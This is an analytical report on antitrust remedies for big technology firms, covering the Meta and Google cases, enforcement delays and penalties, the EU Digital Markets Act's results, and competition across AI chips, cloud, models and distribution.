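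Giphy survived its sale to Shutterstock, which licenses pictures and video. Shutterstock agreed to keep supplying Meta's apps and planned to earn money from advertising, though it expected very little revenue from Giphy in the first year. In January 2025, Shutterstock agreed to merge with its rival Getty Images. The sale removed Meta's control over the images that other apps used, but it did not turn Giphy into a serious competitor in advertising.

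Soon after Meta bought Giphy, the CMA ordered it to keep the business separate during the investigation, so there was still a business to sell three years later. Few authorities have this advantage when they try to undo a deal.

### Why undoing a purchase is harder than blocking it

An authority that blocks a purchase before it closes only has to preserve existing competition, but it has to predict how that competition would develop. When Facebook agreed to buy the photo app Instagram in 2012, Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue, and few people could have known whether it would become a serious rival.

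Waiting gives regulators better evidence about how the market develops. Kwoka and Valletti argue that agencies let too many harmful mergers through and should use this evidence to correct their mistakes. They cite a database of 41 American cases since 2006 in which companies sold businesses after a merger had closed. In 11 of these, the sale came at least three years later. Usman adds that a company that once operated independently is easier to split off than a product its owner developed in-house.

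But regulators who wait still cannot tell what the smaller company would have become by itself. Instagram grew to billions of users with Facebook's money, engineers and advertising system. Meta says this investment made Instagram a success, while critics say it would have succeeded anyway and competed with Facebook. Neither side can prove its claim, because Instagram did not stay independent. While regulators wait, the companies combine their software and staff, and advertisers get used to buying from both through one system.

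The authority may also have approved the deal. Patel (2020), in *Merger Breakups*, notes that US agencies had reviewed and cleared nearly every technology merger that critics wanted to undo. Clearance does not prevent a later challenge, but a company that invested for years after an approval can reasonably complain if the government changes its mind. Buyers may also invest less if they expect this to happen often.

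### How Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta tested how well regulators can challenge acquisitions many years after they happen. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. In December 2020, the FTC sued the company, accusing it of buying competitors to protect a monopoly, and asked the court to order the sale of Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial began in April 2025.

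On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not when it made the purchases. The law the FTC used allows an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or about to. The FTC said that Meta dominated "personal social networking", in which people keep up with friends and family. Boasberg found that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube, and that its share of this wider market was too small for a monopoly.

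The market had changed a great deal since the purchases. TikTok was not available in the United States under that name until 2018. Meta's apps had changed too. Meta said in its appeal brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), that friends' posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's.

The ruling can be read as evidence that waiting worked, because a new competitor succeeded without help from a court. On that reading, a forced sale in 2025 would have disrupted two popular services to solve a problem that no longer existed. But the judge did not decide whether the purchases harmed competition before TikTok arrived. If Instagram would have been a strong rival to Facebook without the purchase, users and advertisers lost several years of competition that no later order could restore. Meta also helped create the market that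 the judge examined by deciding how many videos from strangers to show in its apps.

New York and dozens of other states also sued in December 2020, but Boasberg dismissed their case because they had waited too long. An appeals court agreed in 2023. The limit on late lawsuits does not bind the federal government in the same way, but the FTC's delay still hurt its case.

The FTC appealed in January 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce and others have urged the appeals court not to revive the case, disputing the FTC's view of social media competition and of the law that allows it to sue, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. The FTC again asked the court to reinstate its suit in October, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports. No decision had been made public by early December 2026. Even if the FTC wins, a sale will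 still be some way off, and more than fourteen years have already passed since Facebook bought Instagram.

### Too few cases for a general rule

US agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, and still have monopolisation trials ahead against Amazon and Apple, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. *In Defense of Breakups* (Van Loo, 2020) observed that the government had not broken up any large company in recent decades, and attributed this partly to the widespread belief that breakups are an extreme measure. That belief is hard to test while courts keep refusing to order breakups.

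The completed sales of PowerReviews and Giphy are weak evidence of what would happen if Google sold Chrome or Amazon separated its shop from its marketplace, because both businesses were small and had recently been independent. TikTok's American business also got new majority owners in January 2026, but under a national security law that was not meant to restore competition.

The forced sales in the EU evaluation involved gas pipelines and waste collection, not technology platforms. Claims that breakups work better on platforms, or that they would be a disaster, therefore rest mostly on theory and on cases from other industries.

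The AT&T case best supports breakups that separate a bottleneck, such as a local telephone network, from the businesses that depend on it. Google's AdX and ad server resemble that situation more than Instagram and Facebook do. Even for AdX and the ad server, the authority would have to show that a simpler rule would not be enough. In Canada, a rule requiring equal access was enough. In *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer recommend a breakup only if the benefits are substantial and no cheaper measure can achieve them.

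## Why do remedies arrive late, and what makes firms obey them?

A breakup or a rule of conduct helps competitors only if it arrives while they can still use it and the company complies. Microsoft's rivals in Europe and Apple's app developers in the United States each waited more than three and a half years after the ruling in their favour before the order helped them much. Both companies complied soon after a further defeat in court.

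### How long a case takes

The European Commission takes about 45 months on average to reach a prohibition decision and about 26 to accept commitments, according to Wolters Kluwer. Some of the difference probably reflects which cases companies choose to settle.

These averages leave out the years before anyone investigated and the time between the decision and a change competitors could use. The table covers both periods for five cases. A remedy counts as working once competitors could use it on terms worth accepting.

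| Case | Conduct began | Complaint or opening | Decision | First working remedy | Appeals ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, server information (EU) | Oct 1998 | Dec 1998 | Mar 2004 | Oct 2007 | Sept 2007 |
| Google, price comparison (EU) | Jan 2008 | Nov 2009 | June 2017 | Disputed | Sept 2024 |
| Google, search (US) | 2005 | Oct 2020 | Aug 2024 | Feb 2026 (contracts only) | Pending |
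| Apple, outside payments (US) | Feb 2011 | Aug 2020 | Sept 2021 | May 2025 | Pending |
| Google, advertising technology (EU) | 2014 | June 2021 | Sept 2025 | None by Dec 2026 | Pending |

The starting dates for the two American cases are the dates of Google's first paid default deal with Apple and Apple's ban on links to outside purchases. No judge found that the violations began on those dates.

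Not all of that early time was delay, because Google still had strong rivals in search in 2005. A default contract may harm nobody in such a market but shut competitors out once the company dominates it. An authority that acts after the fact has to wait for this to happen and then notice it.

Delays after the decision are harder to excuse. Microsoft took 43 months to provide a working remedy and Apple took 44, about as long as the Commission's average investigation. A company that loses a case can therefore expect to keep much of the benefit it is defending while lawyers argue about the order.

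### Where the time goes

In the American search case, gathering evidence took the longest. The government sued in October 2020, and the two sides spent almost three years exchanging documents and questioning witnesses before the trial began in September 2023. Judge Mehta ruled eleven months later. He took another thirteen months to decide on remedies and three more to settle the exact wording of the judgment, which took effect two months after that.

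Wolters Kluwer lists deciding infringement and remedy separately as one way to speed up European cases. The thirteen months between Judge Mehta's liability and remedy rulings in the Google search case are a reason to doubt that. But skipping the remedy stage can waste even more time. The appeals court threw out Judge Jackson's order to break up Microsoft partly because he had held no hearing on remedies.

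Appeals delay a remedy mainly when a court suspends the order in the meantime. Because of its appeals, Apple did not have to allow links for the first 28 of the 44 months, and it spent the other 16 defending its fee. Microsoft also asked for a suspension in Europe, but a judge refused in December 2004. Almost all the later delay came from Microsoft's poor documentation and high prices.

An appeal in one case can delay others. In October 2026, Google was trying to pause a New York trial over its advertising technology. Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers replied that the government's victory was strong and that Google's appeal would not disrupt their case, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

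Even after an order takes effect, people must be in place to run it. Mehta appointed the first three members of Google's technical committee on 21 January 2026, but they could not start properly until 30 March because the two sides were still negotiating contracts on their duties, confidentiality and legal protection. On 2 April, the government sent Google the committee's request for advice on security standards and an interview with one knowledgeable employee. The US Department of Justice told the court that Google had provided neither by 4 May. Google responded faster when the committee demanded documents about its syndication deals, and began delivering them within four days.

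### When does it pay to disobey?

Suppose a company earns an extra €20 million for every month it ignores an order. It sees a 50% chance of an eventual €400 million fine, so the expected fine is €200 million. Now suppose the authority instead threatens a €50 million penalty for each month of disobedience, again with a 50% chance of collecting it.

| Length of delay | Extra profit | Expected one-off fine | Expected monthly penalties |
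|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | €100 million | €200 million | €125 million |
| 10 months | €200 million | €200 million | €250 million |
| 24 months | €480 million | €200 million | €600 million |

With the one-off fine, delay is profitable only if it lasts long enough. A company that expects the fine regardless has no financial reason to stop. With the monthly penalty, each extra month costs €25 million on average and brings in only €20 million, so the company does best to comply at once. The example is simplified. A long delay may also make a fine larger or more likely, but companies often pay years later, which makes any penalty cheaper.

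A recurring penalty with a low cap soon stops working. The Dutch authority charged Apple €5 million a week over dating apps, but only up to €50 million. After ten weeks, Apple could keep disobeying without paying more unless the authority imposed a new penalty.

In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day, because its documents had been incomplete for 187 days. Microsoft's server and tools division had worldwide revenue of about $11.5 billion that financial year, or more than $31 million a day, so the fine came to roughly 6% of the division's revenue over the same period. EU law allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, which would have been about three times what Microsoft was charged.

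Complying would not have cost Microsoft all of the division's revenue, some of which came from databases and programming tools. But an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to produce, so nearly all the revenue from any lost sales would have been profit. If withholding the information protected even a tenth of the division's sales, Microsoft gained more than it lost to the fine. It kept its royalties high for another 15 months after the fine.

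Microsoft's delay in documenting its protocols was less clearly deliberate than its delay in cutting the price, which it could have done at any time. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports that the documentation was supposed to take nine months. Microsoft had never properly recorded how its protocols worked, and some of the engineers who knew had left. A larger fine might have made the company hire more people sooner, but it could not have produced records that did not exist.

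Fines also do little to prevent mistakes, and Microsoft said the missing browser screen was a mistake. Firms face other threats, though. A judge can lengthen an order, as happened to Microsoft in the United States, or take away the profit from disobedience, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did when she held Apple in contempt. Sometimes the prospect of a new case is enough. According to Arnao and colleagues, Google gave up its paid choice screen on Android to avoid proceedings for non-compliance.

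### Who checks the company's work?

A penalty deters a company only if somebody can tell that it has disobeyed. With technical orders, this can require reading the company's code.

Microsoft's American technical committee had three members, but by 2006 it had grown to 40 people including staff. It worked from Palo Alto, California, and from offices near Microsoft's in Washington State. Its engineers read source code, questioned employees and tested Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before their release. They also installed software at Microsoft's facilities to check whether real traffic between computers matched what the documents described.

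The committee also set deadlines. Microsoft had seven days to deal with a high-priority error in the documents and 17 days for a medium-priority one, and it closed hundreds of complaints under this system. Microsoft's protocol programme had 10 people supporting it at the start and 800 by late 2008, although European pressure accounted for part of the increase.

Arnao and colleagues consider the committee a success. It got Microsoft to produce documents that a judge could never have checked alone. But the committee could only improve compliance with a remedy that came too late for companies such as Novell.

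The European Commission tried something similar. Its 2004 decision provided for a trustee, paid by Microsoft, with independent access to the company's documents, premises, employees and source code. In September 2007, the General Court struck down both the trustee's powers of access and the requirement that Microsoft pay.

Since then, the Commission has used trustees only when the company agrees. Supervision is therefore hardest to arrange when a company fights the case, which is probably when it is most needed. Tosini and Whelan found that implementation problems were more frequent and more severe after prohibition decisions than after commitments. The lack of trustees may be one reason, but a company is also more likely to carry out a remedy it helped write.

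### The committee that watches Google

The search judgment gives its technical committee much the same powers as Microsoft's had, including access to source code and algorithms. MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) names the first three of the committee's five members. One of them, John Abowd, is unusually well suited to the job. As chief scientist at the US Census Bureau, he worked on publishing statistics without exposing the people behind them, and the committee faces a similar problem with Google's search records.

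Google pays for the committee, but the government approves its budget and staff. This arrangement has already led to a dispute. PYMNTS reports that in February 2026, the government and the states wanted full-time members paid about as much as senior Silicon Valley executives, and Google disagreed.

Recruiting engineers may be difficult for another reason. To prevent conflicts of interest, members and staff may not work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards unless the court approves. The agreed list of companies that this rule would cover, in the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 14 August, includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and seven others. These are among the companies where a search or AI engineer would most likely want to work next.

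The committee also needs information from companies that depend on Google. In May 2026, Google asked that its lawyers automatically receive, with each recommendation, everything from third parties that the committee had considered. The government wanted to provide only what the committee had relied on for its main points. Google said this would deny it a fair process. It had some reason to worry, since the committee advises on how often Google must share data and how many search results it must supply.

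But a small search engine that buys its results from Google may not complain if it expects Google's lawyers to read the complaint. For this reason, the US District Court for the District of Columbia mostly sided with the government. Google can still ask for information that it thinks the committee has left out, and can object to any recommendation in court. Google also won a smaller point, which lets it show a company's confidential information to more people if it asks the company and gets no reply.

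Arnao and colleagues propose several ways to keep the committee from stalling. It should have an annual budget so that it does not need approval for the cost of each investigation. Routine disputes that last more than 30 days should count as a problem unless there is a strong reason for the delay. When Google refuses or postpones access, it should have to give its technical reasons to the committee and the competitor at the same time. Competitors and experts should test Google's proposals before they take effect.

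The guide suggests that the committee recommend daily penalties or a pause in the judgment's six-year term if Google still delays. These are the most useful proposals because they would stop Google from gaining by waiting. But the committee cannot impose either one, so the government would have to ask Judge Mehta. Google could then respond, and this process would also take time.

The 30-day limit would be demanding. Google had already gone 32 days without responding about the security interview when the government reported the delay. The guide's contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, which stand to gain from strict enforcement. The guide's advice on budgets and deadlines is still sensible, and much of it follows what Microsoft's committee did.

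### Orders before the final decision

Interim measures deal with delay more directly by making the company change its conduct during the investigation. The Commission has had this power under the current rules since 2004 but first used it in October 2019, against the chip maker Broadcom. It suspected Broadcom of using exclusive deals to keep rivals out of the market for chips in TV set-top boxes and modems. Less than four months after opening the case, it ordered Broadcom to stop applying these terms in contracts with six manufacturers. The Commission did not use the power again until June 2026, when it acted over AI chatbots on WhatsApp, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026).

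Broadcom settled in October 2020 with commitments that last seven years. The case took less than 16 months, compared with an average of 26 months for cases that end in commitments. The interim order may have encouraged Broadcom to settle, since it had already stopped the company from using the clauses. But the clauses may also have been worth too little to Broadcom to justify a long case.

Nobody has established whether Broadcom's competitors benefited. The team that evaluated EU remedies had no trustee's reports, and the main companies in the market refused to tell it whether the commitments had made a difference. The case shows that the Commission can act quickly, but it provides almost no evidence on whether this helps.

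Interim measures are risky because the authority may turn out to be wrong, but this matters less when the order is easy to reverse. Broadcom could have put its exclusivity clauses back into its contracts if the Commission had dropped the case. An interim order to share data would be much harder to undo.

Companies may also disobey a quick order. In April 2020, France's competition authority issued an interim order requiring Google to negotiate with news publishers over payment for showing their articles. The next year it fined Google €500 million for breaching the order. Google settled the case in June 2022 by making commitments. In March 2024, as Arnao and colleagues recount, the authority fined it another €250 million for breaking some of those commitments, and found that Google had failed to cooperate with the trustee monitoring them.

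## Have rules set in advance done better?

A rule set in advance should spare competitors most of the wait, because it doesn't require a case against a particular company, as even an interim order does. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the largest test of this idea so far, brought quick changes to many products. But Apple, Google and Meta spent a year or more resisting duties that threatened their revenue, and there is little evidence that rivals other than browsers have gained many users.

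### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, app stores, operating systems, social networks and cloud computing. A company becomes a gatekeeper for one of them if its size suggests that other businesses must go through it to reach customers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which sets out the evidence for its formal review of the law, gives the size thresholds. The company must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, also for three years.

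A company can check these numbers itself, and the Commission does not have to define a market or prove a monopoly, which is where the American case against Meta failed.

The Commission does not designate services on size alone. A company above the thresholds can argue that its service is not an important gateway. By April 2026, companies had made this argument 15 times. The Commission accepted it outright in seven cases, rejected it in three and investigated the other five further. It can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad software in 2024.

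Companies can also escape the rules by making a service smaller. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace until fewer than 10,000 remained, and in April 2025 the Commission took Marketplace off the list of services the rules cover, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

At the end of 2025, the list had 23 services from seven companies: Google, Amazon, Apple, Booking, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance (TikTok's owner). The European Commission added Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 8 December 2026 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

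### From a general duty to a fine

A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply with whichever of about twenty duties apply to its service. For example, it may not combine a person's data from different services without consent, or stop hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. It must also let people move their data to other companies.

Some duties are too general to follow without more detail. Google has had to share search data with rival search engines since March 2024, but the Act does not specify how to protect users' privacy or calculate a fair price. Rivals made no meaningful use of the dataset Google offered.

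The Commission can fill such gaps with a specification decision, a binding list of what the company must do. It has six months to finish the decision and consults the public, but it cannot impose a fine through this process. In July 2026, it specified which search data Google must share, how to anonymize it, who may apply for it and how to calculate the price. Google must start sharing on these terms in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

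If a company breaks a duty, the Commission can open a non-compliance case. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence. A company that ignores the Commission's decision risks recurring penalties of up to 5% of its daily turnover. Google's parent company takes in more than $1 billion a day, so at the maximum rate these penalties would exceed its €430 million fine of July 2026 in about ten days.

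### What the first cases achieved

By April 2026, the Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases.

| Company and issue | Opened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, browser choice and defaults | March 2024 | Closed in April 2025 after Apple made changes |
| Apple, offers outside the App Store | March 2024 | €500 million fine, April 2025 |
| Meta, consent to combining data | March 2024 | €200 million fine, April 2025 |
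| Google, favouring its own services in search | March 2024 | €460 million fine, July 2026 |
| Google, offers outside the Play Store | March 2024 | €430 million fine, July 2026 |
| Apple, terms for rival app stores | June 2024 | Undecided in April 2026 |
| Google, lower rankings for parts of news sites | November 2025 | Undecided in April 2026 |

The fines were far below the maximum. Apple's was about 0.15% of its annual revenue of roughly $390 billion, so the fine alone gave Apple little reason to comply early.

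The Meta case shows how a company can satisfy part of a duty while avoiding its purpose. Meta let Facebook and Instagram users choose between allowing it to combine their data for personalised ads and paying a monthly subscription for no ads. The Commission objected that the Act entitles people to an equivalent service that uses less of their data. Meta added an option for less personalised ads in January 2026, nearly two years after the duty took effect.

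Other companies changed their products without a fine. Google stopped requiring a Gmail address to set up an Android phone. Booking dropped contract terms that barred hotels from charging less on other sites, although hotel associations say its ranking algorithm still penalises hotels that do. Apple made rival app stores easier to install in July 2025, three months after the Commission's preliminary finding against it. Epic, which runs one of those stores, reported that the share of people who gave up during installation fell from 65% to 25%.

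A specification decision may also have helped other companies connect to the iPhone. In March 2025, the Commission told Apple to open nine iPhone features to other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices, and to handle requests for access more openly. Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025, and it said in its 2026 compliance report that 22 had led to a new solution. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026, before any such decision applied to it, and had released nothing in response. The comparison is rough, because Android was already more open and some requests may have been unreasonable.

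Even a change in contract terms can leave rivals no better off. Apple used to require every iPhone browser to run on Apple's browser engine, the software that turns a page's code into what people see. It dropped this rule in the EU, but engine makers say other contractual and technical barriers still keep them out. In November 2026, the Commission was still in talks about effective browser competition on the iPhone, according to Open Web Advocacy's *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority*.

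### Was it faster than an antitrust case?

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | December 2020 | 0 |
| First gatekeepers designated | September 2023 | 33 |
| Duties take effect | March 2024 | 39 |
| First fines | April 2025 | 52 |
| Google fined | July 2026 | 67 |
| Google must share search data on the specified terms | January 2027 | 73 |

An EU prohibition decision takes 45 months on average. The DMA's duties took effect in slightly less time and applied to six companies at once. This advantage grows with each later designation because the law already exists. Booking, for example, was designated in May 2024 and had to comply that November.

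Enforcement has been quicker too. The first two fines took 13 months from the opening of the case, and Google's took 28. By comparison, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, upheld the Commission's 2018 fine over Android only on 2 July 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026). Appeals could still slow the DMA, as Apple and Meta have both challenged their fines.

Access to Google's search data allows a more direct comparison. The US government sued Google two months before the Commission proposed the DMA, and the first competitors in both the US and the EU are due to get the data around the start of 2027. If neither process is delayed further, the lawsuit and the rule set in advance will each have taken about six years.

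Part of the European delay was avoidable. The Commission spent 22 months discussing Google's offer before it opened the specification proceedings, which took less than six months. If it had opened them when the duty took effect, rivals might have had useful data about two years earlier.

### What changed for users and rivals

Consent screens have produced the largest measured response. At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse to let the company combine their data, and on some screens up to 90% do. Refusing takes one tap and users usually lose little by it, unlike switching search engines. The Commission does not name the companies or estimate how much the refusals reduce their data advantage, so these figures do not show that rivals became more competitive.

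Far fewer people move their data elsewhere. The European Commission reports that "thousands" of people use the new tools and that around 40 other companies have connected to them. Nearly every listed service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so even 45,000 people would be only one in a thousand of a single service's users. One reason may be that a copy of someone's old purchases or posts is useful only if another company offers a worthwhile use for it.

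Messaging was supposed to be a better test because it has strong network effects. The Act therefore requires Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger to rivals that ask. The requirement first covered messages between two people and expanded to group chats in September 2025. Meta must also support calls by September 2027.

Two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched connections to WhatsApp in November 2025, 20 months after Meta published its terms. Larger messaging companies had expressed interest but had not connected by April 2026. No published user numbers show whether anyone has left WhatsApp as a result. Many people may see little need for connections between messaging apps, since they can install several for free.

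The Act may also deter harmful conduct. The Commission has received evidence that gatekeepers held back from such conduct because it was watching them, but it gives no examples. Deterrence is a central argument for acting early, but it is almost impossible to verify without the companies' internal records.

### Did hotels and shops lose visitors?

To comply with the ban on self-preferencing, Google removed some links to its own services from search results and gave comparison sites more space. Trade associations say this pushed their members' websites out of sight. They report that small hotels lost 20–30% of their web traffic or direct sales, and that some retailers lost 40–50% of their unpaid search traffic.

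Such a shift can be expensive. If a guest books a €100 room through a booking site that charges 15%, rather than on the hotel's own website, the hotel keeps only €85 and may raise its prices. Some of the sites that gain are gatekeepers themselves.

Some loss is plausible, since giving space to comparison sites leaves less for other results, but the associations' figures are weak evidence of its size. The associations want better placement for their members, and their figures have no comparison group. Google also introduced AI answers in the EU in March 2025, which may have reduced clicks to many websites. A better study would compare direct bookings at similar hotels in the EU and in a country where Google kept its old layout.

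### What the law costs

Some people in the EU have had to wait for new products. In June 2024, Apple said that uncertainty about the DMA would keep three features from EU users that year, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after its US release. In September 2025, Apple also blamed the Act for delaying live translation through its earphones and a function that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac.

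The Act did not prohibit any of these features. Apple chose to hold them back until it could meet, or avoid, a demand to make them work with rival products. A company that dislikes a law also has a reason to make its customers notice the inconvenience. But making a feature work with other companies' devices takes longer than building it only for Apple's own, so opening the system may have caused some of the delay.

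Gatekeepers say that compliance is expensive, and some want the EU to abolish the law. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) acknowledges costs but gives no total. It argues that only a handful of very large companies bear them directly, and that the costs will fall once engineers consider the rules from the start.

Smaller businesses can bear indirect costs, as the hotels' complaints suggest. ACT, a group that represents app developers, says in its press release *Commission’s Review Focuses on Cosmetics Rather Than Substance* that the Commission "has not stopped to ask what those changes cost". Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding. Apple also paid for the study that found that lower commissions in the EU rarely led to lower app prices. These ties matter, but ACT's criticism is largely fair, since the Commission's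 review does not try to weigh costs against benefits in monetary terms.

### The gatekeepers' objections and the review's answer

Several gatekeepers complain that their duties are unclear. The Commission replies that a company can request a specification decision, and that none has. This is a good answer, although a company may reasonably fear that asking will bring stricter terms than it would have chosen itself.

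The companies also argue that opening their systems endangers privacy and security, and that regulators overestimate demand. The 102 requests to Apple show that other businesses want access, but they don't show how many customers will use the resulting products. The Commission includes security safeguards in its decisions, and it allows companies to protect devices that are opened to outside apps, provided that the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate.

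The companies' complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss. They want oral hearings and an independent hearing officer, as in EU antitrust cases. The Commission says its procedure protects their rights within the short deadlines that lawmakers chose. But the DMA is faster partly because companies have fewer chances to contest a decision before it takes effect, so a mistake by the Commission is more likely to do harm. The EU courts are considering some of these objections.

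The EU's first formal review of the Digital Markets Act, published on 28 April 2026, concluded that the law was "fit for purpose" and needed no revision, though it had not yet reached its full potential. Many of those consulted wanted to extend it to AI and cloud computing. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission will instead concentrate on enforcing the existing duties.

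The Commission reviewed a law it enforces, two years after the duties began. It relied mainly on compliance data, consultations and reports from companies that had gained users. It claims that separate antitrust cases would have taken longer and cost more, but gives no estimate. The timetable supports the claim about speed for most duties, but not for search data. The Commission plans to collect more quantitative evidence before its next review in 2029.

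### Narrower laws in Britain and Japan

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act took effect in January 2025. Under it, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates a company for up to nine months before designating it, then writes duties for that company alone. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google's search engine and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. In January 2026 it proposed its first duties for Google search, including ranking results fairly and giving publishers more control over the use of their articles in AI answers.

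Duties written for one company should fit it better than general ones, but they have not saved Britain any time. An expert panel recommended such a system to the government in March 2019, more than six years before the first designation.

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act covers only the main software on smartphones, such as operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. Parliament passed it in June 2024, and Apple and Google have had to comply in full since 18 December 2025. Apple opened iPhones in Japan to rival app stores that month. The results so far in both countries are designations, proposals and new options for users. No one seems to have independently measured the effect on prices or rivals' market shares yet.

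### How far did the DMA really act in advance?

The DMA's authors took many of its duties from cases about conduct that had already caused concern.

| Duty | Earlier European case |
|---|---|
| Do not favour your own services in rankings | Google's price comparison, 2017 |
| Let users choose a browser or search engine | Microsoft, 2009, and Google's Android, 2018 |
| Do not combine personal data without consent | Germany's case against Facebook, 2019 |
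| Do not stop sellers offering better terms elsewhere | Amazon's e-book contracts, 2017 |
| Do not use sellers' private data to compete with them | Amazon's marketplace, opened in 2019 |

Google had dominated search in Europe for well over a decade when the DMA's duties took effect. The DMA is therefore mostly a test of whether a general rule can repair established markets faster than separate cases can. It provides much less evidence about what happens when a government acts before one company dominates the market.

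The duties that had no close model in earlier EU antitrust cases have been used least so far. They include sharing search data, moving personal data and connecting messaging apps. Rivals made little use of the search data because of the terms on which it was offered, and said they would use a better dataset. It is still unclear whether the other two are little used because the companies made the tools too awkward or because few people wanted them.

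The Act does let the Commission intervene before a company has a lasting hold on its market. If the company will foreseeably gain one, the Commission can impose a limited set of duties on it. As of April 2026, the Commission had never used this power.

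## How far does the AI market resemble the platform markets?

The Commission's unused power to act before a company gains a lasting hold on a market would matter most in a young one such as AI. No company has the kind of lead in AI models that Google has had in search. The markets for cloud computing and for the apps and devices people use to reach AI look more like the old platform markets, and several of the same companies control them.

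### From the chip to the user

Suppose a lawyer asks the assistant in her word processor to summarise a contract. The software company sends the text to an AI model, which another company may have developed. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips designed for AI. A company that dominated applications, models, cloud computing or chips could hold back rivals in the other three.

| Layer | Leading companies | Signs of entry | What makes switching hard |
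|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Google and Amazon design their own | Software written for one type of chip |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Small European providers | Proprietary features and long spending commitments |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Chinese models that anyone can download | Little for simple tasks |
| Distribution | OpenAI, Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta | New personal agents | Defaults, stored history and connected accounts |

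Google is active in all four layers, since it also controls Android, Chrome and its search engine. Microsoft has a cloud business, Windows, Office and a large stake in OpenAI.

### Chips and clouds are hard to leave

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how these layers connect. FTC staff obtained internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to publicly reported figures, the three cloud companies had invested $24.3 billion in these partnerships.

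In return, the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud. If a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $800 million of it there, the investor gets most of its money back as revenue, and rival clouds lose a big customer. Anthropic's 2023 agreement with Amazon reportedly committed it to spending $4 billion over five years.

Moving to another cloud takes a long time even if the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Changing chips means rewriting software, because Nvidia and Amazon each make programming tools that work only with their own chips. When the FTC staff wrote their report, Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips had to replace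 them if it moved to another cloud.

The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, and some of it is dated. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve the growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Demand has grown too, so start-ups may still struggle to get chips, but the 2023 shortage does not prove that they do.

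*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Amazon has about 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. These shares are far below the 91% that Google had in publisher ad servers, but they cover all cloud computing, and the shares for AI may differ. European providers had only 15% of their home market in 2024.

Customers can depend on a company even if its market share is modest. The European Commission found that proprietary technical features make it difficult for customers to leave Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, and that both companies' investments in AI are making it harder. An outage of Microsoft's services in November 2026 affected hospitals, schools and police forces.

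### Models compete, at enormous cost

Whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has the best model depends on the month and the test. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70%. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

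The network effects that protected Windows and still protect WhatsApp are weak for AI models themselves. Windows had a free rival in Linux, but few people wanted a computer without the programs they knew. Open-weight models are in a better position than Linux was, because a company can often replace the model behind its application without users noticing. A chatbot also does not become much more useful to one person because her neighbours use it.

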